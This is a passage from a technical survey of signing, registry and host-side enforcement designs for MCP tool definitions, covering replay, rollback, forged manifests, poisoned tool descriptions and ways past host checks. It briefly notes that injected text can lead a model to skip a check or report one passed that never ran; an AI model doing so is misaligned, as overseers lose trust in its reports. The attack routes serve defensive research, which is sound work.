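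The host uses the `signer` field to choose which key to look up in its trust root. Without this field, an attacker with another accepted key could replace Acme's signature with their own on the identical text and pass as the tool's source. The host must never take the key from the document, because a forger would simply include a matching one. Each key should also belong to a single party. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of signed requirements that agents pass to one another, first used one secret key shared by all the agents. A shared key can't show which agent signed, and an outside verifier who received it could sign documents too. The study then replaced it with a separate key pair for each agent, using Ed25519, a common signature scheme. All 600 test signatures made with the wrong agent's key failed verification.

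A validity period limits how long an attacker can use an old document. Without a signed end date, the document stays acceptable for as long as the host accepts the key.

The last field, the code digest, is a hash of the program behind the tool. *MCP-38* lists attacks that change a server's code or one of its dependencies (the libraries it relies on) but not the tool's interface, so every other field in the document would still match. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a signed release as one exact package of manifest, code and dependencies, identified by a hash of the whole package. However, if the publisher updates to a compromised library, the new signature covers that library too.

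A host can compute the digest only for code it receives. It never sees the program on a remote server, so in the example above, `code_digest` would be a claim that the host can't check. Bhatt and colleagues suggest instead signing a hash of the service's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests the service accepts. This detects changes to the interface but can miss changes to the code behind it. In one of their examples, the provider of a wallpaper tool alters it to search the user's documents for financial files but still calls it version 1.0. The hash would stay the same if the altered tool accepted the same requests as before.

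A single signature should cover all the fields. If Acme signed each field separately, an attacker could combine the permissions from one version with the description from another, and every signature would still be valid.

### Turning a document into one sequence of bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and the same JSON document can be written in many ways. These two lines describe the same object:

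```json
{"name":"query_orders","version":4}
{"version":4,"name":"query_orders"}
```

Key order has no meaning in JSON, so a program that reads either line gets the same name and version. But the lines contain different sequences of characters, so their SHA-256 hashes differ. If Acme signs the first line and a server's software later outputs the second, verification fails even though nobody has tampered with anything.

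Canonicalization prevents this by converting a document to a single sequence of bytes before hashing. The signer and the verifier apply the same rules, such as sorting the keys alphabetically and removing optional spaces. Both lines above then become the first one. The rules also have to cover details such as whether to write a number as `4` or `4.0`, and whether to write "é" directly or as the code `\u00e9`.

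Repeated keys are more dangerous because programs handle them differently. Given `{"risk":"high","risk":"low"}`, some programs keep the first value and others the last. If the verifier keeps one and the gate keeps the other, the signature can be valid even though the gate reads a value the verifier did not check. A strict verifier rejects any document with a repeated key.

A system can avoid canonicalization by sending the exact bytes the signer signed and reading the fields only from those bytes. Signed web tokens work this way. In MCP, however, the tool definition arrives as ordinary JSON inside a larger message, so a host needs a canonical form to compare it with a signed copy.

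In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) tested their framework, which signs individual tool calls, with and without canonical encoding. Without it, they rated the stability of verification as low instead of high, which fits the explanation above. The share of invalid requests that the system accepted also rose from 0.8% to 6.7%. This is harder to explain, because inconsistent encoding should make valid documents fail, not make invalid ones pass.

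### The order of the checks

A host that receives a signed definition should proceed roughly as follows:

1. Parse the document strictly, and reject it if a required field is missing or a key appears twice.
2. Look up the named signer in the trust root, take the public key from there, and confirm that this signer may vouch for this tool.
3. Canonicalize the document and verify the signature.
4. Compare the signed identity and address with the tool and server the host is actually dealing with.
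5. Compare the validity period with the current time.
6. Compare the version with the highest one the host has accepted for this tool. Reject a lower version, and also reject an equal version with different contents.
7. Compare the definition the server presented with the signed one. For a local tool, also hash the code and compare the result with the signed digest.
8. Record the version and hash, and only then pass the definition to the user, the gate or the model.

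Until step 3 succeeds, an attacker could have written any part of the document, including its dates and version number. The host saves the version number last because, if it did so before verifying the signature, an attacker could send an unsigned document with version 999,999 and make the host reject Acme's real updates as too old.

### Old documents with valid signatures

In a replay, an attacker presents a genuine signed document again after it should no longer be accepted. A rollback is a replay that returns the host to an older version, usually one with a known weakness.

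Suppose version 3 of `query_orders` accepted any database command as a parameter, and Acme fixed this in version 4 by accepting only a customer number. An attacker who kept version 3's contract and code can offer both to a host. Acme signed them, the name is right, and the code matches its digest, so if version 3 hasn't expired, only the version comparison in step 6 exposes the attack.

That comparison only works if the host remembers which version it last saw. A newly installed host has never seen version 4, so it has no reason to refuse version 3. If an attacker blocks updates to an existing host, the comparison doesn't detect it, because the version the host sees never goes down. Both hosts need a recent signed statement of which version is current. Aun and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which separate signed metadata names the current release. The statement also has to expire,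 or the attacker could replay it too. Short validity periods leave less time for an attack, but the signer has to sign more often, which usually means giving an automated system access to a key.

The published checking procedures for the main designs handle old definitions poorly. In the simplified code from Bhatt and colleagues, a version lower than the approved one triggers a logged warning, and a comment says that policy should "allow, warn, or block older versions". The code then stores the older definition as approved and returns success. A programmer who copied it without adding a policy would have no protection against rollback. The rule in Jamshidi and colleagues (2025) accepts any description whose signature verifies, including an old one.

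The 2026 framework puts a timestamp in every signed request, but its printed algorithms check the time only before signing. The algorithm that later decides whether to accept the request checks only the signature, so an attacker could capture a request, resubmit it a day later and have it accepted. The software the researchers tested presumably checked more than the signature, since it detected 99.1% of replay attempts. With the freshness check switched off, the detection rate fell to 22.8%, and the share of invalid requests accepted rose from 0.8% to 11.4%.

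Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) also give a formula for the remaining risk of replay:

*P*(replay) ≤ *ε* / *T*

Here *T* is how long a request stays valid, and *ε* is the timing uncertainty from clock errors and network delays. The formula covers only expired requests that are accepted because of a timing error, so its implication that a longer validity period is safer doesn't hold in general. A longer period also gives an attacker more time to reuse a request before it expires, which the formula leaves out. To prevent a second payment during that time, the host also has to keep a record of the requests it has already carried out.

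### What the main designs sign

In ETDI, proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, the provider signs a tool definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new version with a new signature, and the client asks the user to approve each version. After approval, the client stores the tool's identifier, version, permissions and a hash of the definition. If a server later presents different contents under the same version number, the hash will not match. This stops a provider from quietly changing an approved definition, which a signature check alone would not do because the provider can sign the changed text. The stored record doesn't include the provider's key, so an implementer would need to add it for the client to detect a new version signed by a different provider.

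In the OAuth form of ETDI, an identity provider, an organization that confirms identities, vouches for the tool by issuing a signed token. The client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts. Each token includes the tool's identifier and version, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different tool. The provider can also revoke a token. But the identifier and version don't show whether the wording of the definition has changed, so the client still needs a signature or hash over the full text.

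Bhatt and colleagues also propose a check before each call. The client sends a policy engine the tool's identity, the intended action, the resource (such as a particular file), and context such as the user and the time. The engine then permits or denies the call. This would supply the per-call check that Mellafe Zuvic found missing from agent frameworks.

The 2026 framework signs tool calls instead of tool definitions. When the model requests a tool, the software builds a manifest containing the user's visible request, execution details such as the tool and the access it needs, and a timestamp. It checks the manifest against a list of policy rules and rejects it if any rule fails. If the manifest passes, a hardware security module, a device that holds the private key, signs its hash. The system then verifies the signature, adds the manifest to a transparency log (a public append-only record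 in which later changes can be detected), and runs the tool.

A poisoned description can lead the model to request a permitted tool with permitted access, and the manifest for that call will still satisfy the rules and receive a valid signature. Including the hash of the approved definition in each manifest would combine the two approaches, and the log would then show which wording the model had read before each call.

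Jamshidi and colleagues (2025) sign the tool description with RSA. They also use a second language model to look for hidden instructions and a simple filter to search for suspicious phrases such as "bypass filter". Theirs is the only one of the three designs that examines what instructions the description contains.

### What the tests measured

Bhatt and colleagues published example code but no measurements of security or speed. They expect token checks and calls to a remote policy engine to cause delays, which they suggest reducing by caching recent keys and decisions.

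Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) report the most figures for their framework. They ran it with three language models on up to 50,000 synthetic manifests and report verification times of at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of invalid requests, and average verification time ranged from 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds. Delays this short would hardly be noticeable next to a language model's response time.

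In one of Jamshidi and colleagues' four settings, the attacker altered a manifest's tool identifier and execution details, and the signature check rejected 99.4% of these manifests. A working signature check should reject all of them, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining 0.6%. In *Signed but Not Safe*, all 900 manifests with a single changed byte failed verification. Jamshidi and colleagues also report that only about 80% of verifications succeeded at every workload size, and they attribute many of the failures to delays in distributing notice that a key was no longer valid. An operator who saw one check in five fail would be tempted to turn the checks off. Their table of settings also has unfilled placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of repetitions, so other researchers would struggle to reproduce these results.

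For the 2025 design, Jamshidi and colleagues (2025) compared the defences on GPT-4 under tool poisoning:

| Defence | Unsafe calls blocked | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 4.83 s |
| Signed description | 47.0% | 5.07 s |
| Phrase filter | 51.5% | 5.47 s |
| Second model | 63.6% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 6.45 s |

Signing made the smallest difference, as expected in a test of malicious content, but even the increase of 5.8 percentage points is puzzling. The check should have blocked every poisoned description without a valid signature and none that had one. The test may have mixed the two cases, or the increase may be random variation, since the comparison gives no number of trials. The extra 0.24 seconds is far more than a signature check takes, and it may have nothing to do with signing, since GPT-4's response times varied by several seconds in the same study.

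The second model accounts for most of the improvement, but more than a quarter of unsafe calls still got through with all three defences active. In a separate test of an email assistant with the full set of defences, GPT-4 and the other models chose a malicious email tool in 7% to 12% of cases, depending on the prompt style.

It is unclear how often the defences block honest tools, because two tables in the paper conflict. One shows that the models blocked between 3% and 10% of harmless calls, while the other gives false-positive rates of 91% to 97%. The lower figures are probably right, because the second table's formula subtracts the share of harmless calls blocked from one, which gives the share let through. Neither table isolates the second model's mistakes. The researchers recommend first running that model without the power to block anything, to see how many false alarms it raises.

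### Compromises outside the designs' scope

ETDI assumes that the user and the host application are trustworthy. Its checks fail if an attacker steals a provider's private key or takes control of the policy engine. The 2026 framework excludes insiders, a compromised model runtime, malicious verification servers, corrupt auditors and keys stolen from hardware from its threat model. The 2025 design assumes that the attacker can register malicious tools but cannot access the infrastructure, including the part that signs.

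A signature check also misses changes made before signing. In *Signed but Not Safe*, all 129 manifests with false requirements inserted before signing passed verification, both with the shared key and with the separate key pairs.

### Remembering the first version instead

The simpler defence that Shaikh and Montaruli recommend is to store the hash of each definition at first approval, which is a form of "trust on first use". It needs no keys and no cooperation from the publisher, so a host's developers could add it on their own.

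Signed tool definitions would fill a gap in MCP. Rashidi (2026) explains in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that a change notification only tells clients to fetch the tool list again, and nothing requires them to ask for new approval. Rashidi replaced a definition after approval using three independently written server libraries, and the change never triggered a new request for consent.

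Stored hashes also catch a rollback on a host that has already approved the newer version, because the older text has a different hash. But the hashes don't show which version is newer or whether the change came from the publisher, so an honest correction and an attack produce the same alert. Users who see many alerts for routine updates may start approving them without reading. A signed version number lets the host show a more useful message, such as "Acme has released version 5" or "this definition is older than the one you approved".

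The first approval is the weakest point, because a tool that was malicious from the start keeps matching its hash. The user's approval is weak evidence that the first version was safe, because approval dialogs show the tools' names and only sometimes their descriptions, according to Rashidi. Each new computer also goes through its own first approval, so an attacker who briefly controls a server can give a malicious version to everyone who installs the tool during that time, while existing users receive a warning. A signature from a publisher the host already trusts would protect new users too, unless the attacker also had the publisher's key.

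## Registries and the identity of signers

A host can check Acme's signature on `query_orders` only if it already has Acme's key and a record that Acme owns the tool. Few users could find this information for every tool they install, so they rely on a registry. Someone then has to decide who owns each name, who may publish under it, who reviews entries, and who is authorized to sign each tool.

Name ownership, publishing rights, review rights and the scope of a key can be decided separately. If Acme owns a name, it still has to choose whether any employee or only a release manager can publish a new version. A reviewer may be allowed to approve an entry but not to publish it. A key that Acme uses for its order tools shouldn't be valid for another team's payment tool.

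The wording of a tool's definition can't establish who owns the tool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbeID* that software choosing tools by description cannot tell the original from identical copies. With *k* copies, its chance of choosing the original falls to 1/(*k* + 1), or about 11% for eight copies.

### Proving control of a name

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers whose backers include Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft. According to the Model Context Protocol, each entry gives the server's name, its package location or web address, and instructions for starting it. The registry doesn't host the code. It was still in preview in November 2026.

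Each server name begins with a namespace that belongs to a GitHub account or an internet domain. A GitHub user called alice can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, and Acme, which owns `acme.example`, can publish `example.acme/orders`. For a GitHub namespace, the publisher logs in through GitHub. The Model Context Protocol's authentication guide describes a longer procedure for domains:

1. Acme generates a key pair.
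2. It puts the public key in a DNS record (a public setting of the domain) or in a file at a fixed path on its website.
3. At login, Acme's publishing program signs a timestamp with the private key.
4. The registry fetches the public key, verifies the signature and lets Acme publish under `example.acme/`.

The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's records, so if a thief copies Acme's private key, Acme has to remove the old record as well as add a new one. Whoever controls the domain also controls the name. If Acme let `acme.example` lapse, the next owner could install a key and publish new versions under Acme's old name.

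The registry now allows only members with the Owner role to publish for a GitHub organization, so that a junior member can't overwrite the organization's servers. Ordinary membership used to be enough. The publishing program's interactive login currently can't read that role, so organizations have to publish through GitHub Actions (GitHub's automated build service) or with a personal access token, a reusable secret that an attacker could steal.

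### What the registry leaves unchecked

The registry also looks for evidence that the publisher controls whatever the entry points to. The checks vary widely, as the Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* and its guide to remote servers show:

| The entry points to | What the registry checks |
|---|---|
| An npm, PyPI, NuGet or Cargo package | The package contains the server's registry name |
| A container image | A label in the image contains the server's registry name |
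| An MCPB file (a prebuilt bundle on GitHub or GitLab) | The address contains "mcp", and the entry includes a SHA-256 hash |
| A remote server | Nothing beyond the publisher's control of the name |

An npm package must contain the name of the server it is listed under, so an attacker can't list Acme's package as her own, because she can't write her server's name into it. She can still copy the code into a new package and list that. For MCPB files, the registry doesn't verify the hash and leaves that to the client that installs the file.

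Until version 1.7.9, the registry software skipped the container check whenever the image's host replied that it was receiving too many requests, according to *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. Any logged-in publisher could then attach their name to an image they didn't control. OSV lists the severity as low, 3.5 out of 10, but the check was the only evidence of ownership that the registry required for containers.

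Remote servers have the weakest check. Mallory may list Acme's web address under `io.github.mallory/orders`, and an entry under `example.acme/` may point to a different company's domain. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should identify entries by name and version, and not infer an endorsement from a shared address. The protocol doesn't allow a published version of an entry to change, but the host gets the tool definitions from the server, so they may change while the entry stays the same.

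The registry's documented requirements do not include a signature over the entry. Glama (2026), a directory that mirrors the requirements, lists four checks: control of the namespace, ownership of the package, an approved source for the package, and limits on a metadata field. The domain owner's key signs only a login timestamp, so a host has nothing to verify later. Publishers may attach up to 4,096 bytes of their own metadata, enough for a hash and a signature covering a set of tool contracts. Hosts would have to agree on a format and do the checking themselves.

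A successful publication therefore shows that the publisher controlled a GitHub account or domain at login. For most packages, it also shows that someone who could publish the package had written the server's name into it. It does not show that the server is safe. Under the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware they learn about but keep servers with known vulnerabilities. They leave code scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy entries from the official list. Antanavicius, a registry maintainer, told Socket that the project was deferring countermeasures against tool poisoning until after its first release.

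When the maintainers of the official registry remove a server, they mark its entry "deleted" but usually leave the metadata available. The documentation tells hosts to use marketplaces instead of the official registry, and each marketplace has to notice the change and drop the server from its own list. The documentation suggests that marketplaces fetch updates about once an hour. A host may therefore keep offering malware for some time after the maintainers remove it from the registry.

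### Admission and delegation

Two academic proposals would have a registry do more than confirm accounts. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2026) proposes a registry based on zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request, including those from inside its own network. *The Trustworthy Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry* (Mas, Vilaplana and colleagues, 2026) offers a blueprint that aims for cryptographic provenance, or signed evidence of where a tool came from, and runtime integrity, which concerns the tool while it is in use.

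Chen and colleagues classify both proposals, along with ETDI and Metere's scheme, as admission defences, which establish a tool's definition, origin or standing when it enters the system. They object that a definition fixed at admission doesn't reveal a later change in behaviour. This objection clearly applies to the registry against squatting, but it may apply less to the blueprint, since runtime integrity is one of its aims.

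Admission matters because a list of registered keys protects nobody if attackers can add their own. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) relies on a registry of keys for companies that run agents, and explicitly assumes that attackers can't enrol keys without approval. If they could, the software would treat their keys like any legitimate company's. The official MCP Registry lets anyone with a GitHub account enrol, which is reasonable for a public catalogue, and the namespace rule still keeps Mallory from publishing as Acme. But a host that trusted every registered publisher would also trust Mallory.

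Liu and Yu's main result concerns delegation, in which one company's agent hands a task to another company's agent. In two of the three designs they compare, only the company receiving the task signs the record of the handover. An attacker who steals that company's key can claim that any other company authorized the work. Their third design requires both companies to sign, so the forged claim fails. In a live test, all 30 legitimate tasks passed verification, and the verifier rejected a claim signed with only the stolen key. Adding the signed evidence raised the average time per task from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds. An attacker with both companies' keys would defeat all three designs.

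A tool registry could use the same rule. If a contractor maintains `query_orders` for Acme, Acme could sign a statement naming the contractor's key, the tool and an end date, and the contractor could sign each release. The contractor's signature alone would not authorize releases of Acme's other tools. Acme could also end the arrangement without changing its own key, provided hosts learned of the withdrawal or the end date had passed.

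### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

A publisher who keeps one signing key for years has to store it safely, distribute the public half and replace the pair if someone steals it. Sigstore, a signing service that npm and Docker Hub use to record where packages come from, avoids this by creating a new key for each signing. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

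1. The signing program creates a temporary key pair.
2. The signer logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub, which issues a signed token stating who they are.
3. The program sends the token and the temporary public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the identity to the key.
4. The program signs the file and can then discard the private key.
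5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature.
6. The publisher uploads the file, signature and certificate to a registry.

A host later checks the signature against the key in the certificate, the certificate against Fulcio's key, and the entry in the log. The certificate has usually expired by then, so the host also needs evidence, such as the recorded time, that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

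The host must also check that the identity in the certificate is the one it expects for this tool, since an attacker can get a valid certificate by logging in with their own account.

Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* shows how a registry can supply a signer's expected identity. Stacklok makes ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, and maintains a curated registry for it. The entry for GitHub's own MCP server names the source repository, the file that defines the build job, the type of machine that runs the job, and the issuer of the identity. In strict mode, ToolHive rejects any container whose certificate doesn't match. The signer is an automated build job rather than a person, and GitHub vouches for the job.

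Keyless signing removes the long-lived key but makes signatures depend more on other parties. A dishonest or compromised identity provider could issue a token for Acme when nobody at Acme had logged in. Fulcio could issue a certificate without a proper token. Anyone who can change the source code or the build job can obtain a genuine signature with the expected identity, and anyone who can edit Stacklok's registry can change which identity ToolHive expects.

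The log helps Acme discover signatures it didn't make, if someone at Acme checks it. Okafor and colleagues point out that the discovery may come too late, because a host has to decide when a file arrives whether to accept it.

The signature also doesn't show how the file reached the host. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. Suppose Acme's internal registry withdraws a tool after a bad review. A copy from a public registry would still verify, because the signature identifies the publisher and doesn't record the review.

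### A correct identity on the wrong file

Okafor and colleagues designed DiVerify for cases in which the certificate names the right person but that person never authorized the signature. They describe an attacker who steals the signer's login, compromises the identity provider, or tampers with the signing program so that it signs something the user didn't intend. An ordinary verifier accepts the signature in all three cases.

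DiVerify adds two kinds of evidence. The first is a set of claims from independent sources, such as a GitHub login, proof that the signer holds a particular security key, and a fingerprint of the device. Each claim includes or is combined with a new random number for that signing session, so that an attacker can't pair an old captured login with a new proof from a security key.

The other kind concerns the signing program itself. A program can't usefully vouch for its own condition, because a tampered version could report the hash of the original. DiVerify therefore requires a measurement from outside the program. In the strongest form, the signing code runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that can prove which code it is running. The result is a proof with three parts:

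*dvp* = ⟨*scopes*, *attestation*, *pk*⟩

The *scopes* are the identity claims, the *attestation* is the measurement of the signing environment, and *pk* is the temporary public key. The host compares the proof with a policy that lists the evidence it requires for this signer.

The table summarizes Okafor and colleagues' analysis for policies that require claims from at least two independent sources. Each cell shows what the verifier does with the attacker's file.

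| What the attacker controls | Ordinary identity-based signing | With extra identity claims | With a measured signing program too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer's login | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| One identity provider | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The signing program | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

DiVerify's lowest setting requires only one identity claim, so an attacker with a stolen login can still sign. Two claims offer no more protection than one if they share a weakness, for instance if an attacker can reset both accounts' passwords through the same email address.

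The last cell of the table may be too optimistic. In the prototype, an unprotected front end passes the signing request to the protected code. A compromised front end could presumably submit a different file from the one the signer chose, and the protected code would sign it correctly. To prevent this, the signer would have to confirm the file's hash somewhere the front end couldn't alter. In Sambrook and Sovio's experiments, agents similarly led a sound keystore to sign the wrong document.

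Okafor and colleagues support the security claims with a formal argument and did not simulate attacks. Their experiments measured overhead, running each configuration ten times. Signing took 41.5 milliseconds with one identity claim and no measurement, and at most 392.4 milliseconds with the full evidence. Verification took up to 353.3 milliseconds, and the proof added at most 28.5 kilobytes. Publishers could easily accept this overhead for occasional releases. The need for special hardware and carefully written policies is probably a greater obstacle.

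DiVerify also protects the policy. A change to the trusted signers or the required evidence needs signatures from both the policy key and a more privileged root key. But a DiVerify signature, like any signature, doesn't show that the file's content is safe.

### Central, federated and organization-run registries

Registries also differ in who runs them, which affects how much one compromise can damage.

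| Type | Who makes the decisions | What it covers | Who is exposed if it is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One public operator | Publicly available servers | Every host or marketplace that relies on it |
| Federated | Several operators, each for its own list | Overlapping selections | Mainly that operator's users |
| Organization-run | The organization's own administrators | Approved tools, including private ones | The whole organization |

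A central registry is best for settling who owns a name. If independent registries assigned names, `example.acme/orders` could belong to a different publisher in each. A single operator can also correct a faulty check once for everyone, as the official registry did with its container check. The Model Context Protocol's working group wants the registry to list most popular public servers. But the group has ruled out choosing between competing servers, and the registry excludes private ones, so a company would still need another source for quality judgements and for its internal tools.

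In a federated arrangement, several registries publish their own lists, often in a shared format. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes directories such as mcp.so and MCP Market, which index servers whose files are on GitHub or personal websites. Federation lets operators specialize and check one another's work. A host could require two registries to name the same signer for a tool, so an attacker would have to compromise both. But if both copied the name from the official registry, their agreement would provide no extra assurance.

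Copying also lets marketplaces change what hosts see. The official registry doesn't require signed entries, so a marketplace could change the package in Acme's entry, and the host would have no signature to check it against. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a secure registry can't protect software after it passes through mirrors, company proxies or re-hosted copies, or moves onto machines with no network connection. A publisher's signature over the entry and the tool contracts would still be verifiable at each of these stages.

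An organization that runs its own registry can control much more than a public operator can. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that companies block direct installation from public sources and list only servers that have passed a review. The review covers the code and its dependencies, searches for malware and exposed secrets, and checks compliance with the company's own policies. The paper also recommends prohibiting servers on users' machines unless the security team has approved them, and running the rest in containers on managed infrastructure. Reviewers who know what the company's agents do can judge whether a tool such as `query_orders` needs write access, which a public operator couldn't know.

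An organization-run registry is therefore the most practical place to produce signed reference contracts today. The official registry can supply evidence of who published a server, the publisher's signature can protect the release, and the company's reviewers can sign the contract that its hosts will accept. This takes considerable work because every update needs another review, and a small company may have to buy reviews from a curated service. A company's registry also gives its administrators authority over all of its agents. DiVerify's rule for policy changes would be a sensible precaution. An administrator who wants to add a signer, or let an existing one sign for another tool, should need a second person's signature from a separately held key.

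## Enforcing the checks on the host, outside the model

Signed contracts help only if the host checks them, and MCP doesn't require hosts to do so. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists the lack of any attestation of a server's capabilities among the protocol's basic weaknesses. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the July revision moved still more of the enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

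### Why the model can't do the checking

Text that can make a model misuse a tool can also make it skip a check, or report that a check passed when it never ran. Metere therefore leaves the model out of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a defence to succeed. He cites Agent-Trust-Bench, a test suite for MCP deployments, in which models with a permissive persona completely missed changes to tool schemas.

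*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) goes further and treats the model as an adversary that may propose any action. It separates the proposal from two later steps, in which a control admits the action and then the component that sends the email or moves the money carries it out. A compromised model can do harm only if both the control and that component let its proposal through.

The host must check tool definitions before they enter the model's context, because a poisoned description can influence the model even if its tool never runs. It must check again before each call, because the model may name a hidden tool, or the server or the operator may have changed something since the last listing.

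### A signed document for each server

Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission (ATSA) is the most detailed published design for such a host. It began with Enclawed, an agent gateway that his company distributes. He wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without gaining every tool they offered. A website certificate shows that the host reached the right address, and OAuth shows that the user may use the server. Neither shows whether the host's organization has approved the server, or for what level of data sensitivity.

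In ATSA, the server publishes a small JSON document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher and version, its clearance (the most sensitive level of data it may handle), the name of the signing key, and a signature over a canonical form of the text. It may also list the addresses where it is valid. The default clearance scale has six levels, including PUBLIC (rank 0), INTERNAL (rank 1), RESTRICTED-PLUS (rank 4) and SCI (rank 5). A server qualifies if its clearance ranks at least as high as the host requires. A hospital or a bank can substitute its own scale.

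The document contains no tool definitions, so a poisoned description from an approved server still reaches the model. ATSA therefore needs to be used alongside signed reference contracts.

The host runs eight checks, labelled (a) to (h), and denies the server at the first failure. The table follows three documents from Metere's published test cases. The host requires RESTRICTED-PLUS and trusts one signer, S, who may vouch for servers up to that level. The first document is genuine and comes from `a.example`, the only address it lists. In the second, S certified the server for INTERNAL, and an attacker then changed the level to RESTRICTED-PLUS. The third is an exact copy of the first, but an attacker serves it from `b.example`.

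| Check | Genuine document | Level raised after signing | Copy at another address |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The document is readable and describes an MCP server | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (b) It names a key and has a signature | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (c) The key is in the host's trust root | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (d) The key has not expired | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| (e) The key may vouch for the claimed level | Pass | Pass | Pass |
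| (f) The signature matches the contents | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| (g) The claimed level meets the host's requirement | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
| (h) The server's address is on the document's list | Pass | Not reached | **Fail** |

The altered document passes the checks before (f) because S is allowed to vouch for RESTRICTED-PLUS. It fails (f) because the level is part of the signed text, so changing it breaks the signature. The copy passes seven checks because every byte is genuine, and fails only (h), because its address is not on the document's list. The address list is optional, however, and a document without one passes (h) from any address. Metere added the address check to his verifier after his own adversarial tests exposed the weakness.

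### Limits on signers and a locked trust root

Enclawed's development version comes with three signers, and check (e) lets two of them sign only for levels up to INTERNAL. Someone who stole either one's key could get a malicious server approved for internal data but not for anything more sensitive.

The limit applies only to levels. None of the eight checks ties a key to particular publishers or servers, so any signer with sufficient clearance could sign a document that names Acme as the publisher. The host's list of approved server addresses limits the damage, since a signed document can't make an unlisted address reachable. But a trust root that recorded which servers each key may sign for would be safer.

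The strict version of Enclawed loads its trust root, a list of keys, at startup and then locks it. Any later attempt to replace the list produces an error, so an attacker who tricks an agent into calling the configuration function can't add their own key. The lock doesn't protect against someone editing the list before startup or altering the host program. It also appears to prevent an operator from removing a signer's compromised key from a running host, so the operator has to restart the host with a new list.

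### The tool allowlist and the log

The operator approves tools separately from servers, by writing a closed list for each server of the tools the agent may call. The list for Gmail includes `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. On every call, the host checks the requested name against the list and repeats the clearance check before it contacts the server. The host rejects a request for an unlisted tool, such as `delete_everything`, even if the server advertises it.

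The allowlist contains only names, so a server can keep the name `create_draft` and change what the tool does. The allowlist also acts too late to protect the model's context. In Metere's design, the model chooses from the server's full tool list, and the allowlist limits only what the host will execute. A poisoned description of an unlisted tool could therefore lead the model to misuse `create_draft`. A host should use the allowlist twice, first to remove unlisted definitions before the model sees them and then to check each call. It also needs to detect changed definitions. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a similar gate, includes both this detection and the interception of calls.

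Enclawed writes its decisions to a hash-chained log, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Anyone who edits or deletes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the chain, so the log needs an outside witness, which Enclawed supports as an option. The log has separate events for an approved server, a refused server, a warning and a refused tool. None of these events records which tools the host allowed, so investigators would need another record to find out what the agent did.

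### What the tests add

Metere wrote the design, the software and the tests. All 48 tests pass, including 20 adversarial ones. He made most of the invalid documents by changing one thing in a valid one, and confirmed that the expected check rejected each of them. The test program also counts network requests, so it would catch the software contacting the server despite refusing a document.

He then used Llama 3.2, an open-weight language model, to generate attacks in bulk. It produced 27,025 distinct tool names meant to get past the allowlist, using tricks such as extra spaces, lookalike letters and added commands. It also produced 14,378 distinct forged documents. The host rejected all of them, and none of the refused tool calls reached the network.

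These totals add little to the 48 tests. The allowlist accepts a name only if it is identical to an entry, so all 27,025 names test the same comparison. A few well-chosen names are enough to show whether the code ignores case or trims spaces, and Metere had already written 31. Llama had no private key with which to sign the forged documents, and Metere points out that a better model would do no better. Malformed documents might have revealed more, because different programs often read them differently, but the test program discarded those. Generating more names also could not reveal that an operator had put a destructive tool on the allowlist by mistake.

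In a live test with Google's Gmail server, the host forwarded an approved call and blocked an unapproved one. Google publishes no ATSA document, so the test exercised the allowlist but not the eight checks.

### Ways past the checks

The open version of Enclawed runs the same server checks as the strict one but only warns when a server fails. It logs the warning and never reports a failure as a success, but the host may connect anyway. This mode is useful during a trial period, when an operator can find out which honest servers would fail. During that time, the checks protect the agent only if someone has written code that acts on the warnings.

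Enclawed also has a fast path for servers that publish no attestation. An adapter that comes with the software, such as the one for Gmail, can set an option called `skipClearancePreflight`. The host then admits the server without running the eight checks and relies instead on the adapter's own signed manifest and the server's entry in the host's list. The manifest is evidence about the adapter's code, not about the program Google is running. Metere added the fast path because public servers don't yet publish attestations, so it is the normal route for them. The log uses the same event name whether the host ran the checks or skipped them. An operator should control who can set this option as carefully as who can add a signer.

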